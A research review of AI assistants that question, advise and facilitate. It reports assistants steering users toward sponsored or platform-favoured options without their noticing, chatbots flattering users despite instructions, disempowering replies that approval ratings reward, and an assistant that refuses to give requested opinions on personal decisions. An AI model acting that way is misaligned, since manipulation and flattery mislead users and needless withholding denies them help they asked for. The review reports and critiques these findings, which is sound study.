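If the assistant asks "meat or fish?", the user chooses meat, which averages 6 against 5.5 for fish, and ends up at C. If it asks "casual or formal?", the user chooses casual, which averages 7.5 against 4 for formal, and ends up at A. Both questions are reasonable and the user answers both honestly, but the first rules out the best restaurant before the user has heard of it.

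An assistant whose owner earns more from C could ask, "Would you like C, or something else?" The other three restaurants average 5.3, so the user accepts C. Banchio and colleagues prove that proposing one option at a time like this gives the platform the best guarantee when it doesn't know the user's tastes. The platform should also vary which option it proposes first, because any fixed order works very badly with some users. With n options, a platform that randomises in the right way can expect at least 1/(n − 1) of what it would earn if it knew the user's tastes, which is a third for four restaurants.

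In this model, users never end up with an option that is worse for them than the average of all the options, which is 5.75 here, so no series of questions could lead this user to B or D. This protection fails if the platform can leave options out without the user knowing. If the user also has nowhere else to go, the platform does best by showing only its own favourite.

The model is theoretical, and real users are harder to steer in some ways. For example, someone who has heard of A can ask for it. People may also dislike the approach that suits the platform. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies in prepared conversations. When the user's needs were still vague, participants mostly preferred questions about features, such as the type of food, to suggestions of particular items. Questions about features might make the conversation more pleasant, but they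 can also steer people, as the restaurant example shows.

There is experimental evidence that assistants can steer people's choices, although not through questions specifically. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book with either a search engine or an AI assistant. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the assistant promoted those books, compared with 22.4% when the books appeared in search results. Most people didn't notice the promotion.

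Questions can narrow a choice even when the assistant has no interest in the outcome, because people can't state a preference about something they don't understand. A first-time hiker may not know that the depth of a boot's tread affects where it is safe to walk. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation if they were unsure. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

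An assistant that only asks questions would have got a guess or no answer in those cases. One that explains why tread matters gives the hiker a new way to compare boots, which is closer to joint inquiry than asking for their size and budget. The explanation can also steer the hiker, but it at least contains a claim they can check.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio points out that by the time an assistant asks about meat or fish, it has already made the most important choice by deciding what to ask and in what order. Banchio and colleagues' work suggests that users of any of these assistants could partly undo that choice by asking which options their answers have ruled out. In the example, a user who had chosen meat would then hear about restaurant A.

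### Measuring the answer and the checking together

Better answers and better scrutiny are separate results, and none of these experiments measured both. Breda and colleagues found that questions led to more accurate diagnoses, but did not measure whether patients scrutinized them. Zheng and colleagues measured scrutiny, but they planted the errors, so their assistant's questions could not have prevented them.

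A test of both explanations could use practical decisions with firm requirements, like the one about the smart lock. Researchers would survey each person's preferences a week beforehand, then randomly assign people to three groups. One would get an answer straight away, one would get questions first, and one would get an answer tailored to their survey responses without any questions. If the third group checked as little as the second, the likely cause would be how well the answer fit, and if it checked more, the likely cause would be the act of answering questions.

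To measure the quality of the answers, independent judges would compare the assistant's own replies with each person's requirements and preferences, without knowing which group the person was in. To measure how carefully people checked the replies, the researchers would replace the same small share of replies in each group with ones containing a known mistake. They would count how many of these mistakes people named, and how often people said a reply had missed a requirement that it had met. They would also time the whole conversation, including the questions.

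The number of faulty replies that get past users depends on how often replies are faulty and how often users notice. Suppose that without clarifying questions, 10% of replies break a requirement and users catch 40% of those, so six faulty replies per hundred get through. If questions cut the faulty replies to 6% but users then catch only 30% of them, about four get through, and asking is worthwhile despite the weaker checking. If questions only cut the faulty replies to 9%, slightly more than six get through, so users are worse off than without questions even though they feel better understood.

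## Investigating a subject together: research and writing assistants

People exploring an unfamiliar subject often can't answer an assistant's clarifying questions, because they discover what they want to know only as they read. Their sensemaking is a loop in which they gather material, try an account of it, notice what doesn't fit, and revise the account or look for different material.

The shop owner might start with the weekly order totals and the idea that the new checkout page puts buyers off. But customers who still see the old page turn out to be buying less too, so the owner drops that idea and looks for something that affected everyone. The owner now needs a record of price changes rather than more figures about the page.

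*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) describes this work as a search for a good representation, a way of laying out data that makes a question easier to answer. A table that splits buyers by page can separate the owner's possible explanations, which a list of weekly totals can't do. In Gary Klein's Data-Frame Theory, a person's account of the data is a "frame" that also guides the search for more data. An owner who already blames the page will therefore tend to look for faults in it, so a poor early account can survive a long time.

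### What a finished report leaves out

An assistant can join an investigation at any stage. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026), which deals with discussions among Wikipedia contributors, divides the work into searching and filtering, reading and extracting, arranging the evidence, and building a case. The AI in its model works on the early steps. Even these steps require judgment, because an assistant that keeps only the important points has to decide which points are important, and the more it leaves out, the more of the interpreting it does.

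The position paper *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) argues that this is risky while people's understanding is still vague, because they may adopt the AI's perspective without checking it. The paper reports no experiment.

Commercial "deep research" tools carry out the whole investigation without the user. The user sends a request, waits for perhaps 5 to 30 minutes, and receives a long report with citations. The user can check the sources but learns little about which explanations the tool dropped or which searches it never tried. If the tool treated the shop owner's request as a question about checkout design, it could produce twenty accurate pages about that without mentioning that fewer people may be reaching the checkout. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, warn that early errors like this compound because nobody can correct them during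 the wait.

### Listening to simulated experts

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents Co-STORM, an early attempt to let the user take part in the research. Its predecessor, STORM, wrote Wikipedia-style articles without involving the user. Co-STORM simulates a discussion among experts, and the user can listen or interrupt. The researchers wanted to help people find "unknown unknowns", things they would ask about if they knew of them.

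Given the topic of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, Co-STORM simulated an AI expert, a geneticist and a molecular biologist. The experts take turns either asking a question or searching the web and answering with citations. When Jiang and colleagues had only the experts talk, the discussion became repetitive and narrow, so they added a simulated moderator. After two answers in a row, the moderator asks about material that the searches found but nobody has used.

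The moderator favours sources that are relevant to the topic but don't answer the question that led to them. It scores each source as follows:

score = √[similarity to topic × (1 − similarity to question)]

Suppose two sources both have a similarity of 0.6 to the topic. One has a similarity of 0.8 to the question that found it, and scores 0.35. The other has a similarity of only 0.2 to its question and scores 0.69, so the moderator is more likely to ask about it. Scoring sources this way steers the discussion towards subjects that neither the user nor the experts have raised.

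When the user asks or says something, Co-STORM searches for information on it and chooses new experts to match. It files each finding under a topic on an on-screen map, and splits a topic once it holds more than ten findings. The map later becomes the outline of a report with citations. The map shows the user what the discussion has covered, but not which explanation the evidence supports.

In tests with simulated users, the moderator mattered more than the variety of experts. A language model graded the resulting reports, and the score for depth fell from 3.77 to 3.41 out of 5 without the moderator but stayed at 3.77 with only one expert. Having several experts may have added little because they all run on the same model with different instructions.

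Jiang and colleagues also recruited 20 volunteers and later excluded one whose usage record was missing. Each person researched one topic with Co-STORM and a related one with either Google Search or a chatbot that could search the web. They then rated both tools out of 5.

| | Google Search | Co-STORM (same 10 people) | Chatbot | Co-STORM (same 9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 4.22 |
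| Breadth | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
| Depth | 3.10 | 4.00 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| Unexpected discoveries | 2.70 | 3.90 | 2.78 | 3.78 |

The differences in unexpected discoveries are statistically significant, as is the difference in breadth between Co-STORM and the chatbot. The other differences could be due to chance. Seven of the ten people preferred Co-STORM to Google overall, and seven of the nine preferred it to the chatbot. However, four of the 19 said the chatbot was better at following instructions when they had a clear target.

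Nobody tested what the volunteers had learned or whether their conclusions were right. The volunteers also said that Co-STORM took less effort, which Jiang and colleagues count as an advantage. It probably is one for someone getting an overview of a field, but it could also be a sign of cognitive offloading. A user who never interrupts contributes nothing to the inquiry and just listens to one model question itself.

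### Redirecting a search while it runs

Ye and colleagues built a research tool called Deep Cognition that gives the user more control. It shows its reasoning, its search terms and a draft of the report as they develop. The user can pause it at any moment, redirect it, tell it which websites matter, or edit the draft. If a request is vague, it asks clarifying questions with a choice of answers.

One participant began by asking about trends in interfaces that help people understand AI models. After answering the tool's questions and adding a dissertation to its sources, the participant was instead investigating which fields researchers in this area had moved to. A tool that accepted only the opening request would have missed this change and answered the original question.

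Thirteen graduate students spent up to 30 minutes each using Deep Cognition on a question of their own, then put the same question to three commercial tools, of which Google's Gemini Deep Research was the strongest. The students rated the tools and their reports from 1 to 5.

| | Deep Cognition | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed control | 4.73 | 3.27 |
| Ease of collaboration | 4.62 | 3.23 |
| Results worth the effort | 4.52 | 4.08 |
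| Report: organisation | 4.39 | 4.31 |
| Report: depth | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Report: coverage | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Report: relevance | 3.77 | 4.62 |

Deep Cognition's high ratings for control are unsurprising, since users couldn't interrupt Gemini's research at all. The report ratings are more informative, because the students found Deep Cognition's reports less relevant and less complete than the ones Gemini produced alone, even though they had steered Deep Cognition themselves.

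Steering did seem to help Deep Cognition, whose reports averaged 4.10 across six qualities with it and 2.52 without. But the students may only have made up for a weak tool's shortcomings. Researchers would have to give the same controls to the stronger tool to find out whether steering improves its reports too.

Ye and colleagues also tested Deep Cognition on 22 difficult questions with known answers from a Chinese test of web research. By itself, it got nine right, the same as Gemini and OpenAI's tool. It got 16 right when steered by four people with graduate-level knowledge, and ten when steered by four people with only middle-school knowledge.

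This is some evidence that steering a search can lead to better answers, and that the benefit depends on what the user knows. But the groups were tiny, and the graduates might have found some of the 16 answers without the AI, since none of them searched without it. Short, single answers are also easier to check than the answers to most research questions.

Participants in the main study got involved when clarifying the question, adding sources they knew and choosing pages to examine, but left the tool to reason and summarise. One assumed that the AI would find the useful information by itself. Leaving these steps to the tool saves time, but users can't easily check later what it chose to keep in a summary without going back to the sources.

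### Roles for the human and the AI

*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which parts of the reasoning an assistant should show. The workshop paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no user study. The framework pairs four human roles with AI roles, and people may move between the pairs several times in one session.

| Human and AI roles | What each does | The shop owner's case |
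|---|---|---|
| Explorer and Guide | The human explores an open problem and the AI suggests directions | What else changed when orders fell? |
| Investigator and Informant | The human asks specific questions and the AI supplies evidence and explains its inferences | Did customers on the old page buy less too? |
| Teacher and Student | The human corrects the AI's concepts, or the AI teaches the human | Should a refunded purchase count as an order? |
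| Judge and Advocate | The AI sets out evidence and tradeoffs, and the human decides | Is less fraud worth 80 lost orders a week? |

The framework also takes eight elements of reasoning from an established guide to critical thinking: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view. A user could object to one element instead of giving the whole answer a thumbs-down, which wouldn't show the assistant what to fix. For example, the owner could reject the assumption that people with the outdated app resemble other customers, and the assistant could then keep the sales figures but redo the comparison.

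This would make it easier to inspect the steps that Ye and colleagues' participants left to the AI. It would also give people more to read, and Kornowicz's experiment with income estimates showed that people can spend longer on extra evidence without making better decisions. The idea also depends on the AI stating the assumptions that shaped its answer. If it lists others that sound plausible, the owner could spend time correcting assumptions that had no effect on the answer.

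### Partners that interrupt a writer

Writers also revise their account of a subject as they write, and may not notice that they need help. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that offer help without being asked. Sixteen people at a large software company used them for a week on their own writing, from technical documents to fiction.

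Writers created each partner by describing its role and the situation in which it should step in, such as when they made a claim without an example. They also chose one or more triggers: a long pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text. When a trigger occurred, a language model used the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of typing to activate up to two partners that suited the moment.

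A small tag then appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. Clicking it opened a short message with a description of what the writer seemed to be doing and a question. The writer could discuss the question or have the partner change the text.

Some writers designed their partners by imagining the finished piece and working out what expertise it would need, while others thought about where they usually got stuck. Of the 54 partners they created, 43 helped with evidence, arguments, critical reflection or ideas, and only 11 with wording. One partner brought up Indian market conditions whenever the writer discussed India, and another suggested what a character might be thinking. For 31 of the partners, writers switched on all three triggers and relied on the described situation to narrow when the partner would act.

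The partners made 1,100 suggestions, or about one for every minute of writing.

| Trigger | Suggestions | Ignored | Opened, with no request to change the text | Opened, with a request to change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Text selection | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Interruptions helped when writers were stuck, had drifted from their goal or had argued only one side. One person writing about a memory leak, a type of software fault, got an idea from a suggestion about how databases behave, which they had never connected with the problem. But a pause can also mean that someone is concentrating, which may be why writers ignored so many of the suggestions that came after a pause. One writer had the opposite complaint, that no partner had appeared when they would have welcomed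 help.

Writers generally preferred questions to instructions, because questions left the decision to them. A question was less useful if they didn't know enough to answer it. One writer said they had missed something because they didn't know about it, so the partner would have to tell them. In such cases, writers often asked the partner for examples.

Writers probably tolerated so many interruptions partly because ignoring a tag took no effort, whereas the provocations in Drosos and colleagues' study stayed on the screen. On average, they rated the partners' help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness.

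Partners meant to stimulate thinking often ended up doing some of the writing. Writers opened 459 suggestions and had the partner change the text in 244 cases (53%). Some already knew what they wanted to say and needed only the wording, so they still did the thinking themselves. Writers were more reluctant to let a partner change the text when it had challenged their argument. A few worried that a button offering to write for them would be too tempting if it was always there.

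Zhang and colleagues state that their study doesn't establish any effect on writing quality or learning. It had no comparison group, and nobody graded the texts.

### Groups with an AI facilitator

The evidence a group needs for a good decision may be scattered among its members. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member receives only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Groups usually spend too much time on facts that everyone already has.

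In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad fact as −1, the full set of 30 facts gave Eldoron 6 points and Myloria 2. But the facts on each member's sheet favoured Myloria.

The groups had ten minutes to discuss the cities in a text chat. Some had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, with no information about the cities. The facilitator's role was to draw out quiet members and track pros and cons. Other groups saw only a reminder to share information, and others had no help.

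Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But only 23% of the groups with the facilitator chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

If the groups with the AI had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but they didn't act on that evidence. Facts about Myloria, which every member had favoured at the start, were more closely tied to the final choice than facts about the other cities. About nine in ten of all the groups were unanimous, and most of these chose the wrong city. The AI facilitator brought more facts into the discussion but didn't reduce the influence of this initial preference.

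*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three, each choosing the best of three job candidates. The facilitator ran on GPT-5 and wasn't given the candidates' ratings either. It sent a message only when it judged one would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Some groups shared one facilitator, and in others each member had a private one.

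All three members voted for the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 with private facilitators, and 15 of 46 with none. Groups with a shared facilitator also brought up an average of 2.3 of the six facts about that candidate that only one member had, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups with none could be due to chance.

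However, facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. If half of the groups without help had been unanimous, the published odds ratios would imply that about four in five facilitated groups were unanimous. The share of unanimous groups that chose correctly would have risen only from about 65% to 69%, and more groups would have agreed on a wrong candidate. The true figures may be more favourable, but the gain in correct votes doesn't by itself show that the devil's advocate kept groups from agreeing too soon.

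The two tasks also differed in ways that could explain the results. Córdova and colleagues told people that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so groups knew how to combine the facts. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, which gave the group something to argue about, whereas all five members in the city task began with the same wrong favourite. The newer model and better-timed messages may have helped too. Running both facilitators on the same task would separate these explanations.

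Neither facilitator gave its own evidence-based opinion about the right choice. An AI that did might influence a group more, since *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research in which groups relied on AI decisions more than individuals did. The influence may also spread through what people say to each other. In two randomised experiments, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) found that exposure to an AI changed the words team members shared and what they paid attention to.

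### Do people reach better conclusions?

In the group experiments, higher ratings for a facilitator didn't come with better decisions. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' study rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, but both led to the same number of correct decisions. Participants in Alsobay and colleagues' study thought the AI was better than the human facilitator at drawing out and summarising information, though more distracting, and their decisions were no better.

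That makes it hard to interpret an earlier study described in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026). Groups made fantasy-baseball decisions with help from AI agents, and 85% of participants said afterwards that the agents' information had strengthened their group's decisions.

The human evidence for Co-STORM and the writing partners consists of opinions and records of use. Among the research and writing tools, only Deep Cognition was tested on questions with known answers while people were using it. Open-ended research has no answer key, but researchers could plant a misleading source early in a search and compare how often people notice it when they can steer the tool with how often they notice it when they receive only the finished report. They could also ask people to defend their conclusions a week later without the assistant,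 and have experts grade the answers without knowing which tool each person had used.

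## Personal decisions: what people ask for and what an assistant can ask back

Unlike a researcher checking a conclusion against its sources, someone deciding whether to quit a job or apologise to a friend can't look up the answer. People used to take such questions to oracles and astrologers, and *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) argues that they now take them to language models. Oracles often answered vaguely, so people had to work out what the answer meant for them. They have less to work out with a language model because its answer is immediate and specific.

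Over-reliance is hard to measure for personal questions because they usually have no right answer to compare with the AI's. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at how people ask them. They sorted the questions into four tasks. Each task has one role for the AI in which it makes the judgment and another in which the user does.

| Task | The AI supplies the judgment | The AI helps the user to judge |
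|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Does this text mean she's upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read this text?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticise me?" | Deliberator: "What might affect whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Plan my evening for me." | Strategist: "What are some options for this evening?" |
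| Writing | Ghostwriter: "Write a text saying I can't come." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer but still firm." |

Both questions about the manager concern the same event. The evaluator would give a verdict, such as that the criticism was unfair. The deliberator might mention what the manager knew at the time and whether colleagues were listening, and the employee would then decide.

### How people ask, and how they think they ask

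Cheng and colleagues had a language model label about 68,000 public messages. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that ends in May 2024, and the rest from 1,058 people who used various models in 2026. People asked for a verdict in more than 90% of their requests about understanding someone or judging right and wrong, and in about 45% of their requests about choosing what to do.

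The 90% figure partly reflects how people ordinarily phrase requests in English. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as a request for a verdict, while "list common reasons for procrastination" doesn't, although both people may want the same list. The labels also don't show what anyone did with the reply.

In WildChat, requests for an interpreter or evaluator grew as a share of personal questions over time, while requests for a strategist shrank. The evidence for the two increases is weak, because both are only just statistically significant and only the increase for interpreters remains when measured as a share of all messages.

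A further 52 people donated their chat histories, about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Requests for a verdict rose steadily as a share of their personal questions. As a share of all their messages, these requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, which could be chance. The first three months contain only 82 messages from three people, so the 7.3% represents six messages. The rise may partly reflect changes in who was using AI.

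Before they saw their results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they put fourth asking AI to decide for them, when it was first. They put second getting information to make their own judgment, when it was second to last.

Some of this mismatch may come from the labels. Someone who types "what should I do?" may only want ideas, and could truthfully report that they use AI to think through their options. But 51 of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" about asking what to do more often than asking for help working it out.

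### Why people ask an AI for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI differently from a person by having 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but it was a language model posing as one. People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human.

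The researchers wanted to test the effect of people's expectations, which should already have influenced the first message, before any reply. But the difference between the two groups in that message was small and could be chance (29.7% against 26.4%). Most of the gap appeared later, so the way the AI replied probably explains much of it. The two groups changed their minds about equally.

A three-week study of 1,015 people supports the idea that replies shape later requests. People asked for a verdict in 5.4% of their messages when their chatbot flattered them, 5.5% when it contradicted them, and 4.4% when it was balanced. Those whose chatbot contradicted them also increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. Designers who want an assistant to challenge its users should therefore check that it doesn't end up judging their disputes.

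Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making models give fewer verdicts. In the first, they added a note to the request saying that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. In the second, they trained the model on pairs of replies, marking the one that left the judgment to the user as better. For example, if a user asked about doing a PhD, the model might describe what a PhD involves instead of recommending one. Both methods worked about equally well.

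They also had models guess the user's goal before replying. Three commercial models guessed roughly half the time that the user wanted a fast answer, while four small open models rarely did. If a designer lets a commercial model decide how to respond, users will therefore often get a quick answer.

Showing people their own history is a gentler intervention. After seeing theirs, 19 of the 52 donors said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did.

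### Questions that come with advice

An assistant can share what it knows without giving a verdict. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) argue that reflective questions work best alongside expert advice, because newcomers to a field often don't know what to think about.

In one study, 80 people considered whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote their thoughts in a blank box. The others spent at least five minutes with one of three chatbots. The first only asked questions, such as which values mattered most to the person. The second only gave advice, sometimes as a long list of strategies. The third did both. For example, it suggested that people consider what they could give up for a while, then asked which parts of their life were non-negotiable.

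Two raters, who didn't know which group each person was in, counted the reasons and strategies people discussed. People with the combined chatbot discussed more of these than any other group. They also revealed more about themselves than people who only got advice. Some people with the question-only chatbot found its questions hard to answer or unproductive.

The groups didn't differ in how deeply people said they had thought. Park and colleagues rightly point out that people judge their own thinking poorly, but their count of reasons is also a rough measure. Someone could add to it by agreeing with a chatbot's suggestion, and ten reasons don't necessarily make a better decision than two. Still, the advice-only group also had suggestions to repeat and produced fewer reasons, so the questions probably explain some of the difference.

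No group used a chatbot designed to pick one of the two options, and nobody followed up on what people decided. The experiment therefore supports giving advice as well as asking questions, but it doesn't test whether an assistant should withhold its opinion.

### A graduate-school adviser that asked about the applicant

Park and colleagues then built Gradschool.chat for people considering a research degree. Users picked a professor and talked to a chatbot that used information the professor had checked. It answered questions and usually ended its replies by asking about the user's research. In one week of November 2023, 173 people had 223 conversations with it.

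In 150 of these conversations, users said nothing about their own interests or experience, although the opening screen invited them to. Most visitors ignored the part of the design meant to make them think, like the pupils who seldom wrote to Khanmigo. Users who said nothing about themselves typically asked around three questions and left, while those who discussed their own work sent six messages on average.

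The researchers blame habits that people formed with other chatbots. But many visitors had a factual question, such as what a professor looks for in a student, and starting by choosing a professor encouraged such questions. People who shared their own work may also have been more serious about applying, so their longer conversations don't show that the assistant's questions held their interest.

Of the 179 ratings users gave, 116 were positive. One frustrated user, who wanted to know whether their interests suited a particular professor, typed, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" The chatbot couldn't know whether the professor would accept them, but it could have compared their interests with the professor's publications and given an opinion on the fit.

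Others found the questions useful. One of the seven interviewees saved screenshots of the questions to think about later, and felt less anxious about approaching the professor in person.

### The same questions on a plain form

People can answer reflective questions without a chatbot. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analyse a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and others answered nearly identical questions on a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to a career and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

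The programme was meant to help people explore and then commit, so less commitment counts against the chatbot. Doubt could still be useful to someone about to choose the wrong career, but the trial doesn't show whose doubts were justified.

Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns. The chatbot had instructions to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it almost never challenged anyone, and it praised people in half of its turns. The praise had no detectable link to people's outcomes.

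The form asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up most doubtful. But people who were already unsure would have hesitated more and so been pressed more, so we can't tell whether the pressure caused the doubt or the doubt led to the pressure. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting these demands and letting people decline to decide. That seems sensible under either explanation, since an assistant that insists on a decision is no longer just helping the person think.

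### What approval ratings reward

Companies often ask users to rate a reply or conversation with a thumbs up or down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that these ratings can favour conversations that risk weakening people's control over their own lives. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads someone to believe something false, to make value judgments that aren't their own, or to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show this directly, so they had a language model rate the potential for disempowerment. Warning signs included an AI declaring someone's partner "toxic" or writing all of a user's romantic messages.

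In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025, severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with at least moderate potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs that they had acted against their own values, such as regretting a message the AI had written for them. Approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, probably because they still believed them.

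High ratings don't prove that people want to lose control. These users may have been pleased because they asked for a verdict and got one, and they never saw a different kind of reply. Cheng and colleagues asked 198 people to choose between a verdict and a less decisive reply to someone else's request. Those who simply picked the reply they preferred chose the less decisive one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those told to imagine that they wanted to develop their own interpretation. The difference is small, especially since the second instruction strongly hints at which reply to choose.

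If a company trains its model on which responses users choose, even a slight preference for verdicts can make the model give them more often, without anyone at the company intending it. People who regret following the advice usually do so too late to correct this, and they may never return to report it.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score an assistant's replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 requests designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so it neither pushed the assistant towards taking over nor protected users from it.

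Developers could ask people a month after getting advice whether they stand by what they did, and use the answers in training. Wu and colleagues' method of scoring whole conversations doesn't measure this, because it covers only the next few turns and its simulated users never act on the advice or experience the results.

Part of the problem is flattery, which developers can reduce without making the assistant withhold its opinions. In Sharma and colleagues' data, excessive agreement was the most common way an AI risked giving people false beliefs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of conversations, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was too agreeable in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Frankly telling a user that their partner may have a point would help more than declining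 to comment.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose sales at an online shop keep falling, and the owner asks an assistant whether to sell the business. The assistant replies that only the owner can decide, and asks what the shop means to them.

The owner can reasonably object that they already know the decision is theirs. They are a competent adult, and asking for opinions is part of how they decide. If the assistant can see from the accounts that the money will run out by spring and doesn't say so, the owner is less able to choose well. The designer has also decided what kind of thinking is good for the owner without knowing anything about them.

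Getting another question instead of an opinion is hardest on people who have nobody else to ask. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. A wealthier person could pay an accountant for an opinion.

Relying on someone else's judgment can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can defer to others without being disempowered, and that losing a skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately or live by their values. Someone who lets an assistant plan dinner has probably given up nothing they care about.

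*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant that withholds its views more than most. When people asked for its opinion on a personal decision, it said it couldn't give advice. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overriding people's requests erodes their trust, and that heavy restrictions lead them to disengage or find a workaround. Someone who is refused an opinion could get one from another chatbot within a minute.

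Defenders of holding back can appeal to what the same person wants at a calmer moment, without claiming that designers know best. One of Cheng and colleagues' 52 donors said they let AI decide when they were under stress, but preferred to figure things out themselves once life returned to normal. Twenty-three of the donors said they used AI more than they would like. Asking a question before answering may give these people what they want on reflection.

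It also matters whether the person deciding forms a view before hearing the assistant's, because afterward they can't find out what they would have thought without it. In a quarrel between partners, the assistant has usually heard only one side, so it isn't paternalistic for it to say honestly that it doesn't know enough to declare the other partner guilty.

These are good reasons to ask something before answering, but not to withhold an answer altogether. Of the 52 donors who said how they wanted AI to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help in reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. So 30 wanted at least as much direction as help, even though they had just seen an unflattering report on their habits. An assistant that refuses to give an opinion would go against their considered wishes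 as well as their request.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a good life for someone. If the user has told the assistant to make them think before it answers, it acts on their authority. Without that instruction, it is guessing that the user doesn't mean what they asked, and the objection that it lacks standing applies in full.

The harm an opinion can do depends partly on whether people follow it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom were advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. By contrast, Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which people were very likely to follow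 AI guidance even when the stakes were high.

### Giving an opinion and still asking questions

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares a good assistant to a fiduciary, an adviser who has to put the client's interests first but leaves the decision to the client. Such an adviser both asks questions and gives opinions, so the practical problem is deciding when to do each.

An assistant can answer first and then ask. It might tell the owner that, judging by the accounts, selling looks like the better choice, explain why, and ask whether anything about the shop matters more to them than the money. The answer itself can prompt reflection. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they had wanted beforehand. Similarly, an owner who is disappointed by the advice to sell may realise that they want to keep the shop. But people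 may stop at the answer, as most did when an early version of the Wayfinding AI put its answer and questions in the same reply.

The assistant could also ask whether users want its opinion or help thinking the decision through. They could save their answer as a default when they are calm and override it when they need to. Many would probably choose the opinion, and some would regret it, but the choice would be theirs.

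*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) suggests a stricter version for devices that handle brain data. The AI first warns of the risks or suggests a less invasive option, then goes ahead if the user shows that they understand. That may suit access to brain data, but a shop owner shouldn't have to show that they understand the risks before hearing an assistant's opinion about the shop.

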